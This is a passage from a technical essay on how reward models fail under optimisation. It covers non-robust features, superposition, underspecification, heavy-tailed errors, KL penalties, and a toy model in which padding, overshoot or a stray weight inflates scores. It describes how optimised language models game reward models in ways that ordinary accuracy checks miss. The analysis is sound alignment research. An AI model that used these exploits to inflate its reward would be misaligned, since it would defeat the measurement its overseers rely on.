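| Dog | −0.9 | −1.1 |

The label times the feature now averages 0.1 instead of 0. A new classifier can learn that higher values mean "cat" and will then classify normal images perfectly, using a feature that no attack of this size could flip.

To measure this leakage, Goh trained a new linear classifier on only the ten features of a robust linear classifier, whose robustness he could verify by calculation. With random targets, the new classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images, so at least some of the original result came from robust cues. Goh compares that with 88%, but Ilyas and colleagues reported 63.3% for CIFAR-10 and 87.9% for the larger photographs, so the leaked share may be larger than his comparison suggests. The 23.5% is also a lower bound, since a deeper network might extract more. With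 the fixed relabelling, the same method gave 6.81%, which is below chance, and Goh concluded that brittle features plausibly explain most of that version's accuracy.

Another commenter, Eric Wallace, found that a new classifier can also learn from the mistakes a first classifier makes on its training images, or from the first classifier's answers on an unrelated dataset. Training on perturbed images might therefore be one of many ways to copy a network's behaviour. Engstrom and colleagues replied that this is close to their own hypothesis, because a copy can succeed on normal images only if the features it copies help predict the labels of those images.

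Both points apply to the test proposed for reward models, in which a fresh model learns only from optimised answers marked as winners. If the optimiser slightly improves an answer while inflating its score, the fresh model may learn from the improvement. A reward model has also learned a good deal about answer quality, and exploits that it scores highly may transfer some of that information to the fresh model, along with the quirk that made them exploits.

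### Patterns that only one kind of training can use

Li and colleagues accept that brittle features predict labels, but doubt that this makes them real features of the images. When trained only on the brittle features of Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, a network that learned from labels kept 64.5% of its usual accuracy. A diffusion model, which learns by removing noise from images, kept 14.1%, and a network trained by contrastive learning, which matches different versions of the same image, kept 7.4%.

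The team then reversed the procedure and extracted brittle features from networks that had learned without labels. On CIFAR-10, features from a contrastive network gave a new contrastive network 60.0% accuracy, a network trained with labels 18.7%, and a network trained to fill in masked parts of pictures 10.1%, which is about chance. Each method seems to have its own brittle features, though the separation isn't absolute. Attacks made with the contrastive objective left a classifier with 70.3% accuracy, and attacks made with a simplified version of that objective left 33.2%. A direct attack on a classifier trained with labels left 0.8%.

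Li and colleagues also challenged the filtering experiment. They trained a contrastive network on the filtered, or "robustified", images, and it classified only 0.23% of images correctly under a strong attack. They concluded that the data are not the only source of vulnerability.

Whether a reward model's exploits have a pattern behind them depends on what counts as a pattern. Suppose that the better answers in a set of comparisons happened to come from a language model that often used headings. Headings would predict raters' choices in new comparisons from the same source, so they would pass the 2019 test of usefulness, but they would be a poor guide to quality elsewhere. An exploit built on headings would fall between the two views, because the pattern in the labels would be real but would result from how the developers happened to collect them.

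### Too many features in too little space

Superposition offers a cause inside the network. A layer represents each feature as a direction in the space of its activations, and sparse features, meaning those absent from most inputs, let it represent more features than it has dimensions. The directions then can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. If each feature i has strength aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1, the network's reading of feature j is

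$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

Interference is the sum of what other active features add to a target feature's reading because they overlap with it. It stays small on ordinary inputs, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. Suppose 50 features each overlap with the target by 0.1, and the attacker can raise any feature by 0.2. Raising the target directly adds 0.2 to its reading, while raising the 50 others adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.

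Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Making the features sparser increased superposition and vulnerability, and adversarial training reduced both. In ResNet18, an ordinary image classifier, they could only measure superposition indirectly, with a tool that splits a layer's activity into separate features. In the last stage of the network, a strong attack raised the number of active features from about 126 to 351, as one would expect if the attack worked through interference. Nobody can yet vary superposition directly in a network of this kind, so the experiments don't show how much superposition contributes to its vulnerability.

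Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a task simple enough that the best attack could be calculated in advance. The network reads evidence for several classes and picks the one with the most. When the network had fewer dimensions than classes, a standard search found attacks close to the calculated ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 is a perfect match). When it had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack at any strength tested.

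Stevinson and colleagues' results on transfer make it hard to call interference purely accidental. On data whose features varied independently, networks with different random starts packed the features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Correlating the features in pairs raised transfer to 33%, and correlating them all in a cycle raised it to 98%, because the correlations left the network only one good arrangement. The data determine which features interfere, even though the interference itself doesn't predict the correct label. Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't necessary for it.

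A reward model's final layer takes a weighted sum of activations, with weights w, so a feature with activation aᵢ and direction vᵢ contributes aᵢ(w · vᵢ) to the score. If the directions of the irrelevant features span the whole space, no nonzero w is orthogonal to all of them, so some irrelevant features must affect the score. An optimiser could raise the score by combining many of these features, and the result might look like gibberish to a person. Reward models built on the same pretrained language model may inherit the same interference, which is one way they could share a flaw. Gorton and Lewis point out that superposition is what lets a network represent so much, so removing this kind of exploit could also reduce the network's capacity.

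### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 gives a rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2. Early data can't distinguish the two, but the first implies about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak and the second about 4.5%.

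Reward models have the same problem. For each comparison, the Bradley–Terry loss moves the final-layer weights along the difference between the two answers' activations. If the compared answers never differ in some direction, the weight in that direction keeps its random starting value. If that value is 0.05, an answer 40 units out in that direction gains 2 points, which gives it a predicted 88% chance of beating an otherwise equal answer. With a starting value of −0.05, the chance would be 12%. About half of these directions raise the score by luck, and one is enough for an exploit. The effect is weaker in practice, because real comparisons vary a little in most directions and training usually changes the earlier layers too.

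D'Amour and colleagues found much the same in a simplified network with random first-layer weights. A small shift in the inputs, chosen to harm one network, tripled its error but barely affected another that was equally accurate on ordinary data. They also trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on normal images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Language models showed the same instability, which depended on the pretraining seed as well as the fine-tuning seed. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports that two reward models with different pretraining seeds gave their highest scores to different answers out of 16 more than half the time.

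D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this failure from a structural one, in which the training data themselves reward the wrong feature. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Because the ink predicts the diagnosis in the training photographs, identically trained models should share this defect, whereas underspecification should give them different defects. If raters favour longer answers, a reward model's preference for length is a structural failure too, but a high score for a rare token is more likely to be an accident of one training run.

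### Predictions

If an exploit is an accident of one training run, it should raise the score of the reward model it was found on and have little effect on others. Nakkiran's attacks behaved this way, but adversarial examples usually don't, and *Ironing Out the Squiggles* counts their frequent transfer as evidence against the accident view. A fair test needs reward models built on separately pretrained language models. Even that test may not settle the question, because the 98% result from Stevinson and colleagues shows that interference can transfer between networks with different starting weights if their data are similar enough.

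Removing the exploit should also not reduce the reward model's accuracy. Developers could test this by adding exploiting answers to the training comparisons as the rejected answers and retraining. D'Amour and colleagues similarly suggest that pushing a model towards the right behaviour need not reduce its ordinary accuracy. A drop in accuracy would not prove that the exploit used a real pattern, because when a model stores features in superposition, robustness uses up capacity that could otherwise support accuracy.

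Finally, a reward model trained only on exploits marked as winners should learn nothing useful about human preferences. Its accuracy on ordinary comparisons should be no better than chance and probably well below it, like that of the classifiers trained on Nakkiran's attacks.

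## The regressional and extremal accounts of how a proxy fails

An exploit leads the reward model to score an answer above its true value, whether the exploit relies on a real pattern or an accident of training. The harm depends on how large these errors can get and which answers have them. On the regressional account, the errors behave like ordinary noise, so a developer should still pick the highest-scoring answer. On the extremal account, the highest scores come from a region where the score no longer tracks quality, so picking the highest-scoring answer can be worse than picking at random.

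### The score as true value plus noise

Write an answer's proxy score as U = X + Z, where X is its true value and Z is the noise. A reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, so the noise isn't randomness in the scoring. It is everything else that moves scores from one answer to another, such as points for headings. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model the noise has a normal, or Gaussian, distribution. Suppose that true value does too, that both average zero, and that they are independent. The expected true value of an answer with score s is then

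$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid U = s] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}\; s$$

The proof uses the remainder X − kU, where k is the fraction. Its covariance with the score U is Var(X) − k(Var(X) + Var(Z)), which is zero by the choice of k. The remainder and the score are jointly normal, so zero covariance makes them independent, and the remainder averages zero at every score. The average of X at a given score U is therefore kU.

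With a variance of 1 for true value and 0.25 for noise, k is 0.8. An answer that scores 3 has an expected true value of 2.4, and the other 0.6 is noise that happened to favour it. The true value of any single answer with that score still varies, with a standard deviation of about 0.45. Under the same assumptions, best-of-n gives these averages:

| n | Score of the answer kept | True value of the answer kept | True value of the best answer among the n |
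|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 3.24 |

At each step, the score overstates true value by more and selection misses some of the available value, but true value keeps rising. *Goodhart Taxonomy* therefore advises anyone who faces only regressional failure to go on choosing the option with the largest proxy value. The overestimate matters only to someone who also wants to know how good the chosen answer is. They can multiply the score by k, or measure the answer again with a second proxy whose errors are independent of the first's. Researchers use the second method when they set aside test data. A much noisier proxy changes the size of the gain but not the advice. If the noise had a variance of 4, a score of 3 would imply an expected true value of 0.6, which is still higher than the expected value at any lower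 score.

The advice doesn't depend on true value being normal. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, a study of best-of-n selection, show that with independent normal noise the expected true value rises with the score at a rate of

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X \mid U = s)}{\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

whatever the distribution of true values. A variance can't be negative, so the expected true value never falls as the score rises. In the example, the rate is 0.2/0.25, or 0.8 again. The case for the regressional account rests on this generality. It needs no strange region and no mistake about the data, only a proxy that is not perfect, and Manheim and Garrabrant call it the most fundamental of the Goodhart effects because no choice of measure avoids it.

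### Whether this is Goodhart's law at all

In *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum user objected to the regressional category. In the basketball example, taller players are better on average at every height. Height was a decent but imperfect guide before anyone selected on it, and it is no worse a guide among the tallest players. It is therefore still a good measure, and no regularity has collapsed under pressure. The critic preferred to reserve Goodhart's name for failures beyond the error that any imperfect correlation implies, but granted that this error may be larger than people expect when a correlation looks strong.

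A co-author of the paper that followed *Goodhart Taxonomy* replied that the later work either conceded or addressed many of these points. There is little left to dispute about the history. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge in a footnote that their categories do not match what the original formulations discussed, and *Goodhart Taxonomy* names the adversarial kind as the main mechanism behind the original law.

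The remaining disagreement depends partly on which statistic has to collapse for a proxy to count as failed. In the example above, score and true value have a correlation of 0.89 across all answers but only 0.53 among the top 1% by score. Within that 1%, though, each extra point of score still goes with an average of 0.8 more points of true value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) judges a proxy by its correlation with the goal among the top scorers. It finds that with normal noise this correlation goes to zero, but extremely slowly, and calls the result a very weak Goodhart's law. Someone choosing answers needs the expected true value, and by that standard the critic is right that the proxy has not failed.

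### Leaving the range where the proxy worked

*Goodhart Taxonomy* illustrates extremal failure with two correlated normal variables, a proxy and a goal, and discards every point outside a ball around the average. The ball determines which points are possible, and it need not be related to the correlation among the points that occur naturally.

Suppose that the proxy and the goal each have a variance of 1, that their correlation is 0.8, and that all points lie within a disc of radius 5. Up to a proxy value of about 3, the cut-off hardly matters, and the goal averages about 0.8 times the proxy. But at a proxy value of u, the goal can be at most √(25 − u²). At u = 4 that limit is 3, below the 3.2 that the correlation predicts. At 4.9 the limit is just under 1, and at 5 it is zero. Drawing more and more points and keeping the one with the highest proxy improves the goal at first but eventually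 returns it to its average.

Fewer than one draw in 30,000 has a proxy value above 4. Someone who tested the proxy on a few thousand draws would find a clear correlation that holds for nearly all points. A word limit on answers could set a boundary on how far score and content can rise together, since words used to raise the score by other means aren't available for content.

Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal failure into model insufficiency, in which the learned relation is too simple, and change of regime. As an example of model insufficiency, suppose an answer of L hundred words has quality L − 0.1L², which peaks at 500 words and returns to zero at 1,000. If all the comparisons involve answers of 100 to 200 words, the straight line 0.2 + 0.7L fits their quality to within 0.025. At 1,000 words, the line predicts 7.2 but the quality is 0. Machine-learning researchers would call this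 underfitting. The error is negligible on the compared answers but becomes large when an optimiser favours much longer ones.

One of the paper's examples of a change of regime is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. In the simplest model of this type, the goal equals M + x when the proxy M is at or below a boundary, and M + y when M is above it. If y is smaller than x, the goal drops by x − y at the boundary and then rises with the proxy again. Lasting harm requires a region where the goal falls as the proxy rises.

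A developer with precise enough data from the ordinary range could in principle detect a model insufficiency beforehand, because the same curve runs through the ordinary and extreme ranges, but no amount of ordinary data could reveal a change of regime. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) relates regressional failure to interpolation, which estimates values within the range of the data, and extremal failure to extrapolation, which goes beyond it. That comparison is the best reason to expect extremal failure in reward models, since reinforcement learning can move a language model well outside the range of answers that raters compared.

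### Noise with heavy tails

The advice to choose the top score depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, with a true value of 1, and half are wrong, with a true value of 0. An answer with score s is either correct with noise of s − 1 or wrong with noise of s, so the probability that it is correct depends on how much rarer the larger error is. The table gives that probability for normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, Laplace noise with a scale of 1, and Student's t noise with three degrees of freedom. The Laplace density falls by the same factor with every extra point of error, while the t density eventually falls only as a power of the error's size.

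| Score | Normal noise | Laplace noise | Student's t noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

With normal noise, the probability of an error drops by a larger factor with each extra point, so a higher score is always stronger evidence that the answer is correct. With Laplace noise, the evidence stops getting stronger past a certain score. With t-distributed noise, an error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 99, so a very high score is almost no evidence that the answer is correct, and the chance that it is correct falls back to 50%, the same as for an answer picked at random.

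Gui and colleagues prove that this pattern is general when true value is bounded and the noise is independent of it. As the score grows, expected true value approaches its maximum under normal noise, reaches a plateau under Laplace noise, and returns to the average under heavy-tailed noise. In their simulations with t-distributed noise, best-of-n clearly got worse before n reached 512 when the distribution had six or fewer degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, true value was still rising at 512, although in theory it must eventually fall.

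El-Mhamdi and Hoang had worked out several cases of the same kind. When the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the noise is exponential, selecting harder on the measure raises the average goal up to a point and then has no further effect. By their formula, the average goal levels off at 0.90 if the noise averages 0.1, and at 0.58 if the noise averages 1. When the noise follows a power law, with a density proportional to x^(−β), the average goal rises and then falls back to 0.5, its value with no selection.

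During that fall, measure and goal are negatively correlated among the candidates that remain. The reason is that power-law errors that exceed a high threshold tend to exceed it by a lot. For a candidate with goal g that passes a high threshold m, the expected measure is

$$m + \frac{m - g}{\beta - 2}$$

With m = 3 and β = 3.5, a worthless candidate that passes has an expected measure of 5, compared with 4.33 for a perfect candidate that passes. The worthless candidate needs a larger error to pass, and the expected overshoot grows with the size of the error needed.

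As a rough guide for thick-tailed noise, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selection can become counterproductive beyond the top √(ρ⁻² − 1) of candidates, where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal over the whole population. With a correlation of 0.99, that is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The guide does not hold for every distribution of the goal. In one case where the goal also followed a power law, but with a thinner tail than the noise, selection became counterproductive only at about the top one in four million candidates, while the guide gives one in 256. If the goal has a thicker tail than the noise, the measure works better the harder one selects.

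None of these cases fits the taxonomy neatly. The same formula produces every score, so the regime does not change, and the failure comes from selecting for noise, which matches Manheim and Garrabrant's verbal definition of regressional failure. But their model of regressional failure assumes normally distributed noise, and the advice to keep choosing the top score is wrong here. The outcome looks extremal, because the relation between proxy and goal held at ordinary scores and vanished at extreme ones.

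### Noise that depends on true value

Normally distributed noise can do even more damage if bad answers have noisier scores than good ones. Suppose that good and bad answers are equally common, that good answers have a true value of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, and that bad answers have a true value of −1 and noise with a standard deviation of 2. Among answers that score 2, 79% are good. The share falls to 67% at a score of 3, 34% at 4 and 6% at 5. Good answers score higher on average, but the highest scores come mostly from bad answers because their scores vary more.

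Gui and colleagues show that with normal noise of this type, as the score grows, the expected true value approaches whichever true value has the noisiest scores. If that value is below average, best-of-n with a large enough n does worse than a random choice. In one of their simulations, where true values ran from about −1.73 to 1.73, the average true value fell by 1.94 from its peak. One of the failing proxies still ranked pairs of answers correctly 82.8% of the time, so the usual accuracy check did little to reveal the failure.

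*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives a related case in which true value is normal with a variance of 1, and scores carry noise with a variance of 4 only when true value lies between −1 and 1. Almost all very high scores then come from answers in that band. The paper states that expected true value tends to 0 as the score rises, but a direct calculation gives 1, the top of the band, because better answers within the band need less noise to reach the same score. Either way, selecting for higher scores eventually stops raising expected true value, even though the noise averages zero at every level of true value.

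El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove an extreme case of this in their Theorem 6, where the average goal among the selected candidates falls without limit as selection tightens. Minus the goal follows an exponential distribution, so very bad values occur but are rare. The noise has the same variance and an average of zero at every goal value g, but its tail is thicker for worse candidates. Its density decays as a power of 4 + 1/(1 − g), which is 5 for the best candidates, 4.1 for those with a goal of −9, and closer to 4 for worse ones. The worst candidates therefore dominate at a high enough measure. Checking the average and spread of the noise at each goal value would not reveal the problem.

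Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption in a more orderly way. If goal and noise are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, the regressional factor becomes

$$\frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}$$

which is the earlier formula when c is zero. With the earlier variances of 1 and 0.25, a covariance of 0.2 lowers the factor from 0.80 to 0.73, and a covariance of −0.2 raises it to 0.94. The factor can turn negative only if the noise varies more than the goal does. Even then, the relation is the same straight line everywhere, so ordinary data would already show a proxy that points the wrong way.

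Another example shows that heavier tails aren't always worse. The goal is exponential with an average of 1, and the noise has a power-law tail and tends to be largest when the goal is smallest. Selecting on the proxy drives the goal to zero, its minimum, and does so faster when the noise has a lighter tail. For a proxy above 100, with the noise at its smallest scale of 1, the average goal is about 0.0001 if the noise density decays as x⁻³, and about 0.00000001 if it decays as x⁻⁵. The severity of a failure therefore depends on which answers have the large errors, as well as on the tail.

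### What a KL penalty can and cannot prevent

Kwa and colleagues asked whether the KL penalty protects true value when the reward is true value plus an error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, and light-tailed otherwise.

Their central theorem says that if the base model's scores are heavy-tailed, another distribution can have an average score as high as one likes and a KL divergence from the base as small as one likes. The construction picks a threshold t and raises the probability of scoring above it to c/t, leaving relative probabilities on each side unchanged. The average score then rises by at least about c, because a fraction c/t of answers score more than t. The cost in KL divergence is roughly

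$$\frac{c}{t} \log \frac{c/t}{P(U > t)}$$

Suppose a policy raises the chance of a score above t to c/t, with c = 10, and that this chance was originally 1/t³, a power-law tail. With t = 1,000, the average score rises by about 15, and the KL divergence from the original policy is 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000, the average rises by the same amount, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If the original chance is instead e^(−t), a light tail, the divergence stays at about 10 nats however large t is.

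A further theorem extends the result to language models. A model generates its answer one token at a time, and the reward depends only on the finished text, so the right token probabilities can produce any distribution over answers. If true value is light-tailed, a KL divergence close to zero also keeps true value close to that of the base model. The resulting language model has an enormous reward, almost no KL penalty and no improvement in true value, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart.

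When the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, loosening the penalty makes true value grow without limit. The formal statement of this theorem omits independence, but the paper's discussion includes it as a condition. The distinction between heavy and light tails also matters without a KL penalty. Suppose we keep only the answers whose reward exceeds a threshold, and the errors are independent. Raising the threshold then returns true value to its average if the errors' tails are heavy enough, and lets it grow if they are light enough.

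These theorems show that bad policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both reward and divergence would grow during training. They worry more about the common practice of adjusting the penalty to hold the KL divergence at a fixed target. Suppose a model can vary the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the reward and how severe each exploit is. To raise the reward further at that target, it makes the exploits more severe and has to reduce divergence elsewhere. Once exploits supply most of the reward, lowering the quality of ordinary answers reduces the reward much less than exploiting less often would.

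A bounded reward rules out the catastrophe but can introduce other errors. For example, financial returns are heavy-tailed, and capping a trading system's reward would remove its incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in an answer's probability more heavily. The paper proves that, for tails heavier than exponential but lighter than a power law, limiting the Rényi divergence also limits how far the average score can rise. For the same tails, it finds that best-of-n avoids the severe form of the failure, because the score can rise only as fast as a power of log n. Both results limit only the proxy score, so they leave open whether true value improves.

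### Are the tails of real reward models heavy?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, the 7-billion-parameter Starling and a smaller one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter language model Pythia. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 sequences written by the chat model Llama 7B. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and used the Hill estimator to measure how heavy the tails were. The smaller model's scores on random tokens looked approximately normal, and so did Starling's scores on Llama's text. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

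Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so the team also searched for token sequences that Starling scored as highly as possible. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's text, and its probability under Llama was about e^(−1340). A model that produced this sequence 1% of the time would incur a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain about 0.019 points of average reward. The paper gives this gain as 0.02571, which doesn't follow from its inputs. By the best-of-n formula, choosing the best of about 1.7 million answers would produce the same divergence. This kind of exploit requires far too much divergence for the reward it gains to cause catastrophic Goodhart.

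The evidence is limited because the search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and because it measured scores rather than errors. Kwa and colleagues argue, however, that light-tailed scores strongly suggest light-tailed errors. If errors were both light-tailed and independent of true value, the kind of overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured should not happen. Kwa and colleagues favour the explanation that error and true value are not independent, and that answers with large errors tend to have features that people dislike.

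*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds* also reports that open reward models often look light-tailed on prompts like those in their training data, so its experiments add heavy tails artificially. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimated the tail separately for each of 500 prompts, with 1,024 answers per prompt, and found tails ranging from light to heavy. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because they use "heavy" in a different sense. They rescale scores to lie between 0 and 1, and call a tail heavy when many answers score near the maximum. Such a tail can't produce the arbitrarily high scores that the KL theorem depends on.

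Gui and colleagues measured the true value of the highest-scoring answers, which is closer to what the theory needs. They used existing data from five tasks where a program can check whether an answer is correct, with 32 answers to each prompt and 13 learned reward models. In six of the 65 combinations of task and reward model, all on coding tasks, the four top-scoring answers were correct less often than the average answer. One of the six involved a 7-billion-parameter Starling model, like the one whose scores had looked light-tailed. Picking the answer it scored highest out of 32, instead of picking one at random, lowered accuracy by 16.5 percentage points.

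The spread of the top scores, measured without checking the answers, predicted these problems worse than chance. The theory explains why, since the same distribution of scores can occur whether the top scores are accurate or useless. In the other 59 combinations, the results fit the regressional account, but selecting from 32 answers could miss rare defects. A defect confined to the top 0.1% of answers would affect about 3% of selections from 32 answers and 63% of selections from 1,000.

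## How one brittle feature can fail in several ways

A small model with one main feature shows how the same pattern in the training data can lead to different failures. The model is a made-up example, not taken from a published paper.

Suppose that the true value V of ordinary answers is normally distributed with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature f, which could be length or a confident tone, reflects value only in part:

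$$f = 0.6\,V + 0.8\,\varepsilon$$

Here ε is noise independent of V, with the same distribution. The feature also has variance 1, and its correlation with V is 0.6. The best estimate of V from f is 0.6f, which we take as the reward model's score. If raters always picked the better of two answers, the score would predict their choice 70% of the time.

### Four ways to raise the score

**Selection.** A developer samples many ordinary answers and keeps those with f = 3, a level that about one answer in 740 reaches. Their average true value is 1.8, so anyone who read f itself as a measure of value would expect too much, which is regressional failure. Selection still raised the average true value from 0 to 1.8. The reward model's score, 0.6f, correctly predicts this average because the factor of 0.6 already allows for the noise in f.

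**Padding.** Reinforcement learning teaches the language model to add 3 to f directly, for instance by lengthening every answer without adding content. The average score again rises by 1.8, but average V stays at 0. This is causal failure, because f is a result of V and raising f directly does not raise V. Among the padded answers, f and V still have a correlation of 0.6, since adding the same amount to every answer's f does not change the correlation.

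**Overshoot.** Now suppose that average V rises with f at a slope of 0.6 up to f = 2, then falls at the same rate. Only 2.3% of training answers lie beyond that point, so the turn has little effect on the fit. The correlation is 0.58 instead of 0.60, and the best-fitting slope is 0.57, so the score is still roughly 0.6f. At f = 5 the score is 3.0 but average V is −0.6, which is worse than a random ordinary answer. This is extremal failure, and it can happen without anyone altering an answer. If best-of-n selects on f, the average V of the chosen answer is 0.83 for n = 10, 0.88 for n = 100 and 0.46 for n = 1,000.

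**A stray weight.** Finally, suppose that another property g, such as an odd piece of formatting, was 0 in every training answer. It then had no correlation with V in training, and its weight stayed at its random starting value of 0.5. The full score is 0.6f + 0.5g, so setting g to 10 adds 5 points without changing V.

| How the score rises | Average score | Average V | Training correlation of the feature with V | Kind of failure |
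|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep ordinary answers with f = 3 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.6 | Regressional |
| Add 3 to f in every answer | 1.8 | 0 | 0.6 | Causal |
| Reach f = 5, past the turn | 3.0 | −0.6 | 0.58 | Extremal |
| Set g = 10 in every answer | 5.0 | 0 | None, since g never varied | Extremal for the whole score |

### What the correlation does and does not settle

The feature f was a real predictor in three of these cases, with almost the same correlation each time, but average V ended between −0.6 and 1.8. Knowing that an exploited feature predicts raters' choices is therefore not enough to identify which kind of Goodhart failure occurred.

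The relabelling test trains a fresh reward model on pairs in which the optimised, worse answer is labelled the winner. If the optimiser had padded its answers, the fresh model would learn that a higher f wins, and it would get about 70% of ordinary comparisons right. If the optimiser had exploited the stray weight instead, the fresh model would learn that a higher g wins, which doesn't help with ordinary comparisons because g doesn't vary in them. It would also learn to prefer a lower f, because the optimiser left f alone and the worse answers would still tend to have the lower f, so it would get only about 30% right.

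The relabelling test would give about 70% for overshoot too, so it can't separate overshoot from padding. To tell them apart, a developer has to look at ordinary answers that happen to have a high f. If these are good, the failure is causal, and if they are as bad as the optimised ones, it is extremal. But in the overshoot case only about one ordinary answer in 32,000 has an f above 4, so a modest sample would miss the answers where the damage is worst.

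Selection and padding also differ in KL divergence when both bring the average f to 3. Selecting for f with the smallest possible divergence raises average V by 1.8 and average ε by 2.4, and the divergence is 4.5 nats. Padding has the same effect as raising ε alone by 3.75, which gives a divergence of 7.0 nats. An optimiser that traded score against a KL penalty perfectly would only reweight the starting model's answers according to their scores. The average V at any given score would not change, so causal failure could not occur.

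Training may not reach that ideal in practice. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation. If writing longer text is easier to learn than writing better text, the language model can learn to pad despite the extra divergence.

### Which case is a non-robust feature?

Padding fits Ilyas and colleagues' definition most closely, because it reverses a predictive feature without changing the correct label. After the rescaling that the definition requires, f has a usefulness of 0.48 on pairs of answers. If the optimiser can add 3 to the f of every rejected answer, the robust usefulness of f is −1.64.

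Each of the other cases fails part of the definition. Selection doesn't change any answer, so it involves no perturbation. In the overshoot case, V changes along with f, but the definition assumes that the correct label stays fixed. The property g has zero usefulness, so it is not a useful feature.

The whole score, however, counts as a useful, non-robust feature, because an optimiser can raise it at will through g, much like the rare-token measure in Nakkiran's objection. It also fails in the extremal way, because its correlation with V holds over the ordinary range but nearly disappears outside it. If the optimised answers had values of g that were unrelated to V and had a standard deviation of 10, the correlation would drop from 0.6 to 0.07. Only the score fails in this way, since g itself was never related to V.

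It therefore helps to distinguish the whole-proxy correlation, between the complete score and true value, from the component correlation, between one feature in the score and true value. Ordinary accuracy checks measure only the whole proxy. Suppose g had varied slightly in training, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and had still kept its weight of 0.5. The whole-proxy correlation would be 0.598 instead of 0.600, and accuracy on pairs would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point. No realistic test set would detect that difference, yet an optimiser could gain 5 points from g.

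The cases also differ in how much new data can help. Any comparisons in which g varies would push its weight towards zero, and comparisons of answers with f above 2 would expose the overshoot. Padding is harder to correct. If raters compare padded answers only with each other, f still has a correlation of 0.6 with V, so its weight doesn't change. Fitting the score to an equal mixture of padded and unpadded answers would cut the weight to 0.18. New data do little about ordinary noise. Gao and colleagues calculated from curves fitted to their experiments that repeatedly retraining the reward model on fresh labels would not reduce regressional failure, although it would reduce the other kind of loss they measured.

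### Answer length as both extremal and causal failure

Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate both extremal failure, where the reward model keeps rewarding length past the point where it helps, and causal failure, where length accompanies informativeness without causing it. They mention in a footnote that optimised models giving very long answers when short ones would be preferred is a real problem they had seen in other experiments, but the footnote does not establish which kind of failure was responsible.

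The two accounts are compatible. Ordinary 300-word answers might be better than ordinary 200-word answers, padding a 200-word answer to 300 words might not improve it, and even naturally occurring 1,500-word answers might be worse than short ones. A language model could encounter all three situations during training. Calling an exploit "length bias" identifies the feature but not the mechanism of failure.

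Gao and colleagues think that causal failure would look much like regressional failure in their experiments, and that extremal failure is the main reason the gold score eventually fell. The worked model partly supports this view, since V falls only in the overshoot case. But the model assumes that padding doesn't take up space that useful content would have filled, and in practice it can.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically how optimising a proxy can begin to lower the true reward. It treats the possible policies, or ways a system can behave, as points in a solid with flat faces. The true reward and the proxy are both fixed linear functions on that solid. An optimiser following the steepest path moves in a straight line that increases the proxy until it hits a face, and then has to slide along it. Sliding can lower the true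 reward even if the first stretch raised it.

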